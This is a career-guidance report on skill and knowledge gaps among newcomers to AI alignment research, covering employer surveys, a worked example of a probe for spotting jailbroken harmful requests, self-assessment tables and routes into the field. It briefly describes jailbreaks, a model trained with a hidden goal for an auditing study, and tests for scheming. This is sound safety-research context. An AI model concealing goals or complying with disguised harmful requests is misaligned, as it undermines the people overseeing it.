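# Common skill and knowledge gaps among newcomers to alignment research

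## What alignment research asks of a newcomer

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether they do. Its main motive is the concern that highly capable AI systems could pursue other aims and cause serious, perhaps catastrophic, harm. Much of the field today consists of experiments on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People come to it from computer science, software jobs, physics, mathematics and philosophy, and those who train and hire them repeatedly report the same shortfalls. In this report, a newcomer is anyone in roughly the first two years of trying to do alignment research, including established academics from other fields. A skill gap is a difference between what a newcomer knows or can do and what a mentor or employer needs for useful work.

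Much of the daily work would look familiar to any software engineer. *Automated AI R&D and AI alignment* suggests that writing and debugging complex code, using computing power and securing good training data are plausibly as typical of alignment research as of machine learning engineering in general. The difference is that alignment researchers can't directly measure what they care about. An engineer who wants a model to get better at mathematics can train it, score it on a benchmark, change something and repeat. Alignment has no such score, as *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out. The direct test would be to see whether a deployed model takes a harmful action that nobody wanted, but nobody can responsibly release a dangerous model to find out. Researchers therefore study proxies, such as tests of honesty, models deliberately given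 a bad trait, and instruments that read a model's internal state. They then have to judge how well the results predict what a deployed model would do.

Bowkis and colleagues use the alignment researcher Jan Leike's scale, which runs from crisp tasks to fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has a clear test of success. Deciding what a paper's results imply is fuzzy, and competent people may disagree about it. Tasks that look crisp often involve fuzzy decisions. Someone testing a model for bad behaviour, for example, has to choose which behaviour to look for, build a setting in which it could appear, and decide whether a given transcript shows it. AI agents already do a growing share of the coding, and in the early stage of automation that the paper describes, people still set the targets and judge how far a result applies beyond the experiment.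 This is a scenario rather than a survey of laboratories, but if it is roughly right, a newcomer will need more than coding skills.

### Empirical and conceptual work

Empirical alignment research tests claims about the safety of AI systems by running experiments on models. Conceptual alignment research uses argument or mathematics to work out what could go wrong with advanced AI and what would prevent it. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes the two by how the work can be checked. On this account, research is conceptual if people can only think and argue about it when they have to decide whether to trust it, regardless of how much original thought went into it. Einstein's relativity was a major conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because measurement and mathematics could test it.

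An auditing experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, illustrates why it helps to be able to check an answer. Neel Nanda, who runs a team at Google DeepMind that studies the insides of AI models, described it in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. The researchers trained a hidden goal into a language model and gave it to several teams, some of which had an extra tool for examining the model's internals. Most of the teams found the goal. The organisers could tell right answers from wrong ones because they had planted the goal themselves.

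Carlsmith lists Nick Bostrom's 2014 case for worrying about alignment as conceptual work, along with the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues to supervise AI systems by having them debate each other. Nobody could check either by experiment. Carlsmith adds that the boundary between conceptual and empirical work changes, since more capable models have let researchers run experiments on deception and on methods of supervision that they could once only argue about. Mathematics has elements of both. Anyone with the training can check a proof, but people can dispute for years whether a formal definition of "agency" captures what they meant by the word.

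An experiment can show a beginner the same afternoon that a guess about a model is wrong, but a mistake in an argument about future systems may go unnoticed until somebody takes the trouble to criticize it. In early 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues held 31 interviews with senior people in AI safety on behalf of MATS, a research fellowship. Interviewees repeatedly said that study and experiments alone are not enough to develop mature conceptual ability, which depends largely on regular debate with other researchers. The interviewers sort researchers into profiles. An Iterator runs experiments fast and learns from each one, while a Connector links theory to experiment and originates research agendas. An Amplifier has enough technical grounding to follow the research and makes other people more productive by managing and communicating. Experienced people tend to combine traits from several profiles.

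### Mentors, employers and an ordinary week

A mentor is an experienced researcher who advises a newcomer on a project. Most mentors also have a full-time research job, so they see the newcomer's work only at a weekly meeting and in short messages between meetings. A hiring manager decides whom a team employs, and the team may be part of a large AI company, a five-person non-profit, a university or a government institute.

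A fellowship is a training programme lasting weeks or months in which newcomers, called fellows, do research under a mentor. *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (Nanda, 2025) describes the typical arrangement as full-time work over several months, with weekly check-ins and a paper to write. Some fellowships also employ research managers, who focus more on supporting the fellow than on the research itself. Jeffrey Heninger, a research manager at MATS, places the job somewhere between researcher and teacher. One fellow needs a partner to work through technical details, another needs help with scheduling, and a third needs someone to talk to about the strain.

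A course teaches a fixed curriculum through readings, discussions or programming exercises, and does not always include research. In self-study, newcomers choose their own material and nobody else marks their work. *August 2025 review* (2025) describes a month in which one self-studier, studying in the evenings around university deadlines, worked through most of the first chapter of ARENA (a set of programming tutorials), reproduced published methods for examining models, and summarized nine papers.

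A junior empirical researcher usually plans her week around the meeting with her mentor. She writes code that asks a model a question a few hundred times, starts it, and reads the first outputs while the rest come in. Half of them are useless because of a formatting mistake, so she fixes it and starts again. She reads parts of two or three papers, usually to answer a question that came up in the experiment. The day before the meeting, she turns what she has into a few plots and half a page of text, and at the meeting she and her mentor decide what to drop. A conceptual researcher spends more of the week working at a whiteboard, writing drafts, and arguing with colleagues.

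### One small project from motive to write-up

A study that Nanda described to 80,000 Hours scales down well enough to serve as an example. Users sometimes disguise a harmful request with a jailbreak, a wording that gets a model to comply where it would otherwise refuse. His team asked whether a cheap tool could spot the harm anyway by reading the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes as it processes a prompt. One such tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers fit to the activations from labelled examples. A common form computes

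p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b),

where *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are numbers chosen in the fitting, and σ, the logistic function, turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The team compared probes with a more complicated method and tested both on jailbreaks that had played no part in the fitting. Imagine a newcomer who takes on one corner of this for two weeks, with a small model that anyone can download.

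She starts by writing a few sentences on the motive for her project. A threat model is a specific account of how an AI system would come to cause serious harm. In hers, someone who wants help with a weapon disguises the request, and the model complies. A theory of change is the chain of steps by which a research result would reduce a risk. In this project, a reliable probe would let a company screen every request at little cost and block the dangerous ones. To write this, she needs to know the risk case, which is the argument that advanced AI could cause catastrophe, and its weak points. She also needs to know how current models behave, because the latest ones may already refuse her jailbreak, in which case she would be studying a problem that no longer exists.

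Next, the newcomer chooses a question and cuts it down to fit the available people, time and computing power, which is called scoping. "Can probes prevent misuse?" would occupy a laboratory for years, so she might ask a narrower question that she can realistically answer, such as "Does a probe fitted on three kinds of jailbreak recognise harmful requests under a fourth?" Scoping draws on research taste, the ability to tell promising questions and experiments from poor ones before the results are in. Taste develops slowly because it may take months to find out whether a question was a good choice. Nanda advises beginners not to worry about taste yet and to rely on someone else's, by taking an idea from a mentor or extending an existing paper. He also warns that novices often become convinced of an idea well before they learn to doubt bad ones.

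She searches the literature before putting serious time into the project. Somebody may have already published the same comparison, perhaps under a different name, and even if nobody has, she will learn from earlier papers which simple method readers expect her to beat. She has to read selectively, skimming forty abstracts and working through two papers properly.

A newcomer testing whether a model's activations differ between harmful and harmless requests needs perhaps fifty prompts and an afternoon for a first experiment. The result will be crude, but it should help her see whether there is any difference at all and which of her assumptions were wrong. At this stage she needs to work quickly and tolerate some confusion. Nanda estimates that researchers often spend more than half of a project working out what is going on and what to do, and he suggests changing approach after two hours without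 learning anything.

Then she writes the code for the full version, or directs an AI coding agent to write it. The most important engineering skill at this step is catching errors that do not stop the program. For example, chat models expect prompts in a particular format. If she gets the format slightly wrong, the model still answers, only somewhat worse, and all the later results look plausible. Coding agents also introduce their own mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example that an agent might name a test for scheming `scheming_test.py`, which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a human reviewer may not think to check for it.

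Suppose the probe now gets 97% of the prompts right. She has to check that result before she believes it. If all her harmful prompts contain a jailbreak and none of the harmless ones do, the probe may have learned only to recognise jailbreaks, so she has to wrap harmless requests in the same wording and fit it again. She also needs a baseline, the simple or standard method that a new method has to beat. If a classifier that uses only the words of the prompt scores 96%, the difference on 200 test prompts is two prompts, and the activations have added almost nothing. She can also run a sanity check in a few minutes by shuffling the labels at random before fitting. If the probe still does much better than chance on fresh prompts, something in her code is leaking the answers.

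These checks depend on her being sceptical of a result she would like to be true. In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host quoted a success rate of 99.9% for the original study. Nanda agreed that the figure was technically correct but said people would be more impressed than they should be, because attackers had spent a great deal of effort on breaking models' refusals and had hardly had a chance to try breaking the probes.

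A newcomer would do well to seek feedback early, with half-finished plots and a paragraph of explanation, though showing weak work to someone whose opinion matters takes some nerve. The write-up needs clear prose and restrained claims. Nanda recommends making one to three claims, each with its evidence, in a blog post, preprint or workshop paper. He notes that people often understand their project for the first time when they write it up, or discover then which experiment they forgot to run.

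### Knowledge, skill and habit

Skill gaps are of different kinds, and fixing one kind does little for another. In the probe project, for example, a newcomer may not know that a new method must beat a simple baseline. This is a gap in knowledge, and a mentor can fill it in a sentence.

A newcomer may also know that a probe needs a baseline and still build the baseline badly. She spends four days tuning the probe and twenty minutes on the word classifier she compares it with, and the classifier loses because it was poorly tuned. She lacks a skill, so another article about baselines will not help her much. Building several of them will, provided she finds out each time what she did wrong. How fast she improves therefore depends largely on how soon she gets feedback on each attempt. A bug in a short script can show up within minutes, which is one reason newcomers can learn to code experiments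 faster than they learn to choose them. Nanda recommends practising on mini-projects, which are throwaway research projects of one to five days, and then spending at least an hour reviewing what worked and what did not.

Some newcomers know that they should compare a result against a strong baseline, and can build one, but leave it out when the result looks exciting and a deadline is close. They lack the habit, and good intentions are a poor remedy because, as *My research process key mindsets truth seeking* points out, having too little scepticism just feels like doing research. It recommends constant effort, built into the research process. For example, a newcomer could adopt a rule that every plot sent to their mentor must show the baseline on the same axes, even when nobody doubts the result.

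Knowledge, skills and habits also differ in how easily an outsider can see them. A mentor can find out what a newcomer knows by asking, and what she can do by setting a task and reading the result. Habits show only over weeks of unprompted work, because an applicant who has just been told that baselines matter will include one even if she doesn't usually run one.

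## Finding out which gaps one has

Since 2024, several organisations have asked AI safety employers what they cannot find in applicants. Their answers are a reasonable place for a newcomer to start looking for her own gaps. But each organisation asked different people a different question, and almost nobody has tested newcomers themselves.

### What employers say they lack

The 31 MATS interviews of early 2024 lasted between 30 minutes and two hours. yams and colleagues spoke to senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, strategists, social scientists and policy experts. They promised everyone anonymity and published a summary of the views the interviewees had in common, without saying how many people held each one. What an employer wanted depended largely on its size, and the interviewers described this pattern using their three profiles.

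Iterators were in the greatest demand. Safety teams at the large AI companies had a backlog of experiments and wanted people who could design and run series of them. They also required very strong software development skills, because a developer new to a huge codebase can easily be overwhelmed. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also wanted Iterators most. Most of these organisations had formed around the ideas of one Connector and had little use for a second. When asked whether another "big ideas" recruit would help, one interviewee said that plenty of such people were around and that many of their ideas weren't very good. As organisations approached twenty staff, they began to need Amplifiers to manage people and projects. Several preferred a candidate who could compromise over one with a strong vision, because they had found that people seldom have both qualities.

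A newcomer's gaps therefore depend partly on the job she wants. Someone who hopes to manage projects for a 25-person group has to follow the research but may never need to write experiment code quickly, whereas an aspiring Iterator must be able to. The report's ranking of profiles is also rough. In the comments, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected that the team's most important vacancy was for a manager, and that research engineers had made its recent work possible. One of the interviewers replied that each manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators, so a team may need a manager most urgently and still need many more Iterators.

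John Teichman conducted a second round of interviews for MATS in the last quarter of 2025, with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. He calls the result a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and only a minority of the interviews dealt with governance. For technical roles, employers wanted deeper training in machine learning and better judgement about how carefully to write code, depending on how long it has to last. They also wanted people who could find their way around a large production codebase (the shared code behind a company's live products), learn existing infrastructure quickly and coordinate with other teams. Teichman describes research taste, which includes the ability to scope a project and set priorities without constant guidance, as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate. In governance, technically strong candidates often didn't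 know how government works, or even which agencies exist. Employers there also looked for people who could explain technical matters to non-experts.

Employers still preferred Iterators in late 2025, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. MATS has not formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up. A newcomer who is good at running experiments would be unwise to abandon that strength because of this forecast.

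Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd got very different answers when they surveyed 38 people who run AI safety organisations (80,000 Hours, *Survey results*, 2025). The leaders said the hardest people to find were chiefs of staff, who help a leader build and run an organisation, and people with policy experience. Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know the AI field were also scarce. Research taste, scoping and large codebases do not appear on the list. Barnes gives no counts, so readers can't tell how many leaders mentioned each need.

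For *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, spoke to more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. BlueDot reports that the main difficulty was finding people who can lead a piece of work independently and who care deeply about AI risk. It illustrates this with composite portraits. The engineer in these portraits can turn a vague request into a working system in unfamiliar surroundings, and the research lead can take a study from the first question to publication. Most of the portraits describe senior staff, so a newcomer who falls short of them needn't be especially worried.

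### Why the lists differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the sources asked different questions. Barnes and Todd asked which qualities were hardest to find in applicants for any kind of job. Their answers include citizenship, which training can't change, and a language that takes years to learn. Teichman asked mainly about technical work and looked for gaps a training programme could fix. His list will be more useful to a newcomer to technical research, while the 80,000 Hours survey will be more useful to an experienced civil servant or office manager, since it suggests that a modest amount of AI knowledge would make their existing skills unusually valuable.

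Accounts of how much experience employers want are harder to reconcile. Barnes told job seekers that they often just need initiative and a willingness to learn, but MATS and BlueDot found that employers want people who need little supervision. MATS attributes this to a shortage of mentors. The contradiction is smaller for technical newcomers, because 80,000 Hours exempts technical research from its claim that a course or fellowship can provide enough background. All three organisations also offer services to the readers they advise. 80,000 Hours runs a job board, MATS runs a fellowship, and BlueDot's article ends by recommending its own free 30-hour course. I would not discount their lists of gaps much because of this, but I would be more cautious about the remedies they suggest.

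Job advertisements provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. In *What 3,654 Job Postings Tell Us About Talent Needs in AI Safety* (2026), Weronika Żurek counted the skill labels on three years of advertisements from the 80,000 Hours job board, up to March 2026. Research appeared on 43% of them, policy on 24%, software engineering on 21% and information security on 19%. At the large AI companies, information security came first, on 49% of 645 advertisements, ahead of software engineering at 39% and research at 37%. Information security is on none of the four gap lists. Advertisements show what employers want, not what applicants lack, and many jobs never reach a public board. Even so, they show a demand for security skills that someone with that background could miss by reading only the interviews.

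### Limits of the interview evidence

To find out how common a gap is, someone would have to examine a sample of newcomers. An employer who says applicants scope projects badly may be thinking of most of them or only a few memorable ones.

Agreement between the reports is also weaker evidence than it seems. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, contributed to both of its interview rounds, and 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* includes his views about which jobs are hard to fill. Żurek reviewed the public material in April 2026 for *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, and warns that she relied heavily on Kidd and MATS outside the section on grantmaking. Since the interviewees are anonymous, the same research lead could have spoken to MATS twice, answered the 80,000 Hours survey and talked to BlueDot, in which case a reader would count one person's opinion four times.

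A rejection does not prove that an applicant has a gap. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (updated in September 2026) points out that fellowships have far fewer places than applicants. Żurek puts the acceptance rate of many research fellowships below 3%, based on her own then-unpublished research. At that rate, a programme has to turn away many people its staff would gladly have taught. In *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* (2026), one fellow describes being rejected by several fellowships before MATS accepted them. They and a co-author went on to give the first spotlight talk at the MATS symposium. The rejection letters had praised the fellow's profile and obscured the reason for the decision.

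A visible gap doesn't always lead to rejection. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026) describes an applicant who joined a stream run by OpenAI's safety team without any machine learning experience on their CV, though one success is little evidence about the odds. *Lateral workshop applications* is more specific about what helped applicants. The workshop's organisers interviewed nearly everyone who could articulate the priorities of the AI safety field, and they suggest that careful thought can partly make up for a lack of experience.

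### Measurements of newcomers themselves

The closest thing to a direct test is *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a set of 31 analyses of applications and mentor ratings from five MATS cohorts. It compares what applicants could show beforehand with what mentors thought of them later. Its figures need some caution because it is unsigned, it is not on MATS's own website, and its origin is unconfirmed.

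For three cohorts, the anonymous analyst compared scores on CodeSignal, a timed programming test, with admission and with mentors' later ratings. The test predicted admission fairly well. A randomly chosen admitted applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one roughly 70 to 78% of the time. But *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* gives correlations with the mentors' ratings of −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02, in groups of 57, 70 and 71 fellows. A correlation of 0 means that knowing one ranking doesn't help to predict the other. These results don't show that programming is unimportant, because mentors rated only the people who got in, and few weak programmers did. But among those admitted, scores were almost no help in predicting ratings, so a newcomer who already does well on such tests probably has more urgent things to practise.

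Research taste is harder to test, but MATS apparently tried. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that 393 applicants took the test, and that their results had a correlation of only 0.03 with a composite score for research, technical and soft skills. The test predicted which applicants the mentors' teams would rank about as well as the composite did, so it probably measured something real. The people who took it were already stronger than average, which complicates the comparison. If the result holds, a good programmer can't assume that her taste is good too, and needs to check it separately.

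Mentors' ratings may not distinguish well between separate skills. When mentors scored fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, the analyst found that a single underlying factor accounted for 60 to 70% of the variation. The halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences every separate score, is probably at least part of the reason, though good fellows may also really be good at everything. A newcomer who asks her mentor "How is my research execution?" may therefore learn only that the mentor thinks well of her. A more specific question, such as "Which of my last five experiments would you have skipped?", is harder to answer from a general impression.

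A newcomer should also ask more than one person. Rugg, who studied the ratings of army personnel, concluded in 1922 that averaging several judgements is more accurate than relying on one rater (described in Saal, 1980).

### One supervisor's weighted list

Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, is the 2024 MATS report's main example of an Iterator. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), he gave rough weights to the qualities he looks for in collaborators. Getting ideas to work quickly accounts for 70%, split into 45% for implementation speed and 25% for the ability to make things work. Choosing a project's direction accounts for 20%, split evenly between day-to-day decisions and the larger choice of what to study. Clear communication accounts for 5%, and the last 5% covers things like being a good teammate and taking feedback well.

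The list is useful for self-diagnosis because Perez describes what he would see a collaborator do. A very fast collaborator can tell him whether an idea worked the day after they agree on it. She has more results than fit in an hour-long weekly meeting, so she has to choose the ones that matter for the next decision. She proposes next steps that he would approve. When something slows her down, she notices and asks for help without embarrassment.

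Perez's list is best read as a record of what one supervisor valued in 2024. He wrote it for experiments on language models and explicitly left out interpretability, the study of models' internals. He weights execution more heavily for junior people because he often chooses the direction himself. The list dates from before AI agents did much of the coding, and the employers Teichman interviewed in late 2025 emphasized taste more. The standard is also high. Perez had only recently met some of the criteria himself after five years of research, and six months in he was still bad at implementing ideas quickly. He thinks most people can reach a good level in 6 to 18 months, mainly through deliberate practice.

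### A two-week log and a table of signs

People are poor judges of how they spend their time, so a newcomer should collect evidence before scoring herself. For two weeks, she can log each half hour of research time under one of five headings: reading and courses, writing code and running experiments, looking at outputs, writing and discussion, and everything else. For each experiment, she can also note when she had the idea, when she saw the first result and what caused the longest delay. If she guesses the totals in advance, she can compare them with the log to see how far she misjudges her time.

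Perez says that productive hours in empirical research are basically those spent coding and running experiments. He sets no minimum share for them, and two weeks at the start of a project will rightly include more reading than two weeks in the middle. A conceptual researcher needs different measures, and could count how many drafts she finished and how often someone competent argued with them.

The table below lists things she or a mentor can observe. The rows on speed, next steps, communication and asking for help adapt Perez's criteria. The row on large codebases draws on Teichman's interviews, and the row on the risk case draws on BlueDot's. The remaining rows come from the steps of an ordinary project, such as the probe study described earlier. The table is meant to prompt a conversation and has not been validated as a test.

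| Gap | Sign that the gap is open | Sign that it is closing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk case | She repeats other people's reasons for the work and has no reply to the first objection | She explains in her own words why the work matters and which premise she trusts least |
| Current models | All her examples of model behaviour come from papers | She has tried the behaviour on a recent model this week and can show the transcripts |
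| Scoping | Her planned experiment could not settle her question | She can say which result would mean yes, which would mean no, and when she will have it |
| Prior work | A reader has to tell her about the closest paper | She can name the two closest papers and say what she does differently |
| Speed of experiments | Weeks pass between an idea and a first result | A well-defined idea usually yields a crude result within a day or two |
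| Large codebases | She rewrites a tool because she cannot follow the existing one | She finds the right place in unfamiliar code and makes a change that her colleagues accept |
| Checking results | The first good number goes straight into the write-up | She lists other explanations for the number and shows which ones she has ruled out |
| Choosing next steps | Her mentor replaces most of her proposals | Her mentor approves most of them with small changes |
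| Communication | Her mentor needs several questions to understand a plot | Her mentor starts discussing the result at once |
| Asking for help | Her mentor first hears of a problem at the weekly meeting, days after it stopped her | She reports the problem the same day, with what she has tried |

She should write down a recent incident for every row before deciding which sign fits. An incident such as "I had the idea on Monday and a plot on Thursday" gives a mentor something to discuss, unlike an opinion such as "I'm fairly quick." If she can't think of an incident, she doesn't yet know which sign fits, and a mini-project will teach her more than further introspection.

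### A worked example

Suppose a physics graduate has been studying alignment in the evenings for eight months. Of the 40 hours in his log, he spent 22 on reading and tutorials, 7 on code and experiments, 2 on looking at outputs, 4 on notes and discussion, and 5 on fellowship applications. He had guessed that half his time was hands-on, but only 9 hours were, less than a quarter. He ran two experiments, and the faster one took six days from idea to result. He spent four of his seven coding hours on one error, which a friend found in ten minutes when he finally showed her the problem.

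He scores himself from 0 (he never shows what Perez describes) to 4 (he nearly always does). The scale is an addition for this example, and only the weights are Perez's. For each criterion,

points missing = weight × (1 − score / 4).

He works alone, so he leaves out the 5% for teamwork and similar qualities.

| Criterion | Weight | His score | Points missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation speed | 45 | 1 | 33.75 |
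| Getting things to work | 25 | 2 | 12.5 |
| Day-to-day direction | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| High-level direction | 10 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Communication | 5 | 3 | 1.25 |

He scores 40 out of 95, and more than half of the points he loses are for slow implementation. The total matters very little. He wants to know where he lost points and whether he would still lose them if someone else did the scoring.

He gave himself a 3 for high-level direction because he has a page of ideas that he finds convincing. His friend reads the same log and gives him a 1, because none of the ideas comes with an experiment that could show it to be wrong. Her score raises the missing points for this criterion from 2.5 to 7.5, but speed still comes first by a wide margin.

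The weights affect the result more than her correction does. An employer who leaves most of the coding to AI agents might prefer to count direction for 70% and execution for 20%. Direction would then account for nearly two thirds of the missing points on his own scores, and about three quarters with her correction. He can act without settling which weighting is right. Perez observes that people who run many experiments also get much better at choosing them, so running more small experiments should improve both his direction and his execution.

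His log suggests that he needs to change his habits. He knew he could ask for help but waited four hours anyway, and another tutorial will not close that gap. For the next two weeks, he picks ideas small enough to test by the following evening, writes down what he expects before each run, and sends his friend any error that has held him up for an hour. He keeps the log going to see whether the six days have dropped to two.

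## How routes into the field produce different gaps

The physics graduate's log isn't surprising, because a tutorial has instructions and an end, so an evening spent on one feels productive, while an experiment can take the same evening and yield only an error message. People who enter alignment research by other routes also practise what their route rewards and stay weak at the rest.

The table below is a first guess about where to look for gaps. The gaps are inferred from what each route requires of people, and employers' impressions support parts of the table. Nobody seems to have measured what newcomers from different routes can actually do.

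| Route | Selects for | Trains | Leaves out | Gap to check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online forums and reading groups | Patience with long arguments and concern about AI risk | Criticising arguments | Results that could prove the reader wrong | Running experiments |
| University machine learning | Publishable results | Experiments, baselines and literature searches | Reasons to prefer one safety question to another | Risk case and theory of change |
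| Software engineering | Working code, delivered on time | Debugging and finding one's way around large codebases | Questions that nobody has specified | Designing experiments and doubting their results |
| Mathematics and physics | Hard problems with exact answers | Abstraction and quantitative reasoning | Machine learning tools and untidy data | Speed of experiments |
| Mid-career professions | A record of getting things done | Management and knowledge of an industry or institution | Recent contact with AI research | Risk case and current models |

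### Forums, reading groups and the surplus of Connectors

Reading groups are cheap to run because they need no computing power, and a participant can finish one without writing any code. Describing his own start to Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, Ryan Kidd of MATS said that the five participants in the MATS pilot came from an early AI safety course, spent six weeks in a part-time online reading group, and then did research projects for two months. Someone who stops after the reading group knows the arguments but hasn't tried doing research.

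Another course is unlikely to fix that. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, from the unsigned set of analyses of MATS applications, counted the kinds of AI safety activity that each applicant listed, such as courses and research programmes. The count predicted which applicants a mentor's team would put on its ranked list barely better than a coin toss. A longer list of activities therefore means little, but the activities themselves may still be useful, because the count treats a demanding research programme and a light course alike.

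Status may also keep people reading and theorizing. According to yams and colleagues, people in the field seem to admire anyone who can present a complete model of how advanced AI leads to catastrophe, although such a model is very hard to get right. Many of these models make no predictions that anyone can check yet, so a newcomer can spend a year winning praise for a wrong theory. If she doesn't explain it in a way other researchers understand, they may keep rejecting it, and she loses the criticism that would have improved it.

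In 2024, yams and colleagues saw that many aspiring Connectors were applying to MATS and similar programmes but few organisations wanted to hire one. They concluded that the field might be attracting too many inexperienced Connectors, who may not be equipped to refine their ideas or lead. Most organisations would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a record of good ideas. Funders of independent researchers also preferred proposals to extend a few existing lines of work rather than start many new agendas.

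Kidd told Haimes that people who run labs already have more ideas than their staff can carry out. But most small organisations exist to pursue one founder's ideas, so their hiring preferences are weak evidence about what the field needs. Teichman allows for this in a 2025 report for MATS, suggesting that training people to set new agendas may help the field more than training more people to work on existing ones.

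Haimes passed on a friend's complaint that the field is training paralegals when it lacks lawyers. Kidd replied that a good Iterator comes up with hypotheses too, but within an established line of research. He also asked how people who call for radically new ideas would recognise one. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, whom MATS gives as an example of a Connector, told Kidd that he would train more people like himself on game theory, evolutionary biology, history and psychology. According to Kidd, Shlegeris's group at MATS typically trains Iterators.

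More recent figures don't suggest an excess of theorists among applicants to the programme. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 1,683 of the 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 chose the empirical track and 687 chose theory, with some choosing both. MATS made offers to 6.4% of the first group and 5.2% of the second. Choosing the theory track doesn't make someone a Connector, but nobody has backed the impression of a surplus in 2024 with a count.

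### University machine learning

A doctoral student in machine learning has usually run many experiments, unlike the typical forum reader. The alignment researcher Lawrence Chan has drawn the same contrast. Her career so far has depended on getting papers past reviewers, who rarely ask which threat model a result addresses. The academics whom yams and colleagues interviewed particularly valued work that connects today's language models to the older literature on AI. Someone with this training may choose a question because it is new and elegant, without asking whether the answer would reduce a risk.

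MATS asked its summer 2026 applicants to rank several AI risks and scored how closely each answer matched a reference ordering. Mentors' teams later ranked 15.1% of the applicants in the top fifth on this score, but only 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. Much of the difference arose before any mentor's team reviewed the applications. The score also measures agreement with MATS, so an academic with a well-argued dissenting view could do badly on it. The analysis doesn't separate academics from other applicants, so it can't show that academics know the case for AI risk less well.

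Academics may also lack the right contacts. Employers told Teichman that they give far more weight to an assessment from an AI safety researcher they know than to one from a professor, since professors describe all their students as brilliant. But publications help. According to *Cross-cohort validation & discovery*, reviewers' scores for publication record were the most consistent predictor of both mentors' ratings and later papers.

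### Software engineering

An engineer usually works to a specification and can use tests to check that her program meets it. In research, she has to decide what would count as an answer before she can write code to find it. Haimes, who also works with Apart Research, another organisation that runs a fellowship, mentioned one or two MATS alumni with very good technical skills who were less rigorous than he wanted when forming and testing hypotheses. He didn't say whether they had been engineers, and one or two people are too few to establish a pattern.

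The application process may not detect this gap. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded 22 hours of work on a single MATS application, which ended without an offer. The general form and individual mentors' questions took 17 hours, the CodeSignal programming test took 2, and a work test took 3. An applicant who has practised arguing and codes fast could do well on the written answers and the timed programming test without ever having worked on a confusing result for a month.

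Seniority makes a large difference on this route. Teichman's interviewees said that experienced engineers notice and correct an AI agent's bad program design, while junior engineers often accept it and leave tangled code that somebody has to rewrite. Senior engineers could also put safety methods into the products of frontier AI companies, where a change has to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. But the companies mostly fill these jobs internally, so a senior engineer from outside is more likely to enter through research, where she has less experience.

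### Mathematics and physics

Several fellowships welcome people who know the mathematics but not the machine learning. Anthropic does not require its fellows to have a doctorate, publications or machine learning experience, and reports that people from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity have succeeded. MATS made a similar appeal for its autumn 2026 programme. Both evidently think that a capable person can close the gap, but yams and colleagues estimated that an Iterator hired from outside the field can need six months or more of preparation.

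The size of the gap depends on the kind of research. *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* used logistic regression to find which scores went with being ranked by mentors in different areas. Among applicants to interpretability mentors, those who scored one standard deviation higher in mathematics, with other scores equal, had about 3.2 times the odds of being ranked. The same difference in software engineering multiplied the odds by about 1.1. For mentors in AI control and oversight, who study how to supervise and constrain AI systems that might misbehave, the figures were about 1.2 for mathematics and 1.6 for software engineering.

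A mathematician who codes slowly may therefore have a better chance with an interpretability mentor. These estimates are rough because interpretability mentors ranked only 41 of their 604 applicants. The estimates also describe only which applicants mentors chose, not whether those applicants later did good research.

"Mathematics and physics" also covers people with very different habits. Kidd thinks he was an Iterator during his doctorate in quantum physics, because he tested new hypotheses within established theories. A physicist who has spent years working out why an apparatus gives wrong readings may need little more than new tools, while someone who has only proved theorems may have no experience with misleading data.

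### Mid-career professionals

According to yams and colleagues, the wider labour market has plenty of potential Amplifiers, and organisations often hire them with little exposure to AI safety. 80,000 Hours similarly says that research managers needn't be great researchers themselves, and suggests that project managers, people managers and executive coaches could all do the job well.

Żurek is less optimistic in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. She thinks organisations can hire outsiders for finance and legal work but usually need people who already know the field to manage programmes. She reports that the candidates available for senior operations jobs are mostly "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors", where "aligned" means sharing the organisation's mission. She calls this evidence anecdotal.

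Kidd's experience also complicates the advice from 80,000 Hours. He finds technical knowledge harder to pick up on the job than operational skills, and most research managers at MATS have some academic background. An accountant may never need to know about current models, but a research manager must be able to tell when a project has stalled. Experienced professionals who lack this technical context probably need to start with the case for AI risk.

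### Too few supervisors

Most of these gaps would close faster under an experienced supervisor. Teichman's interviewees said a senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality suffers, even when the organisation has money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who can work alone from the start. A bad hire would use up scarce supervision, so they rely most on having worked with a candidate themselves or on a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague.

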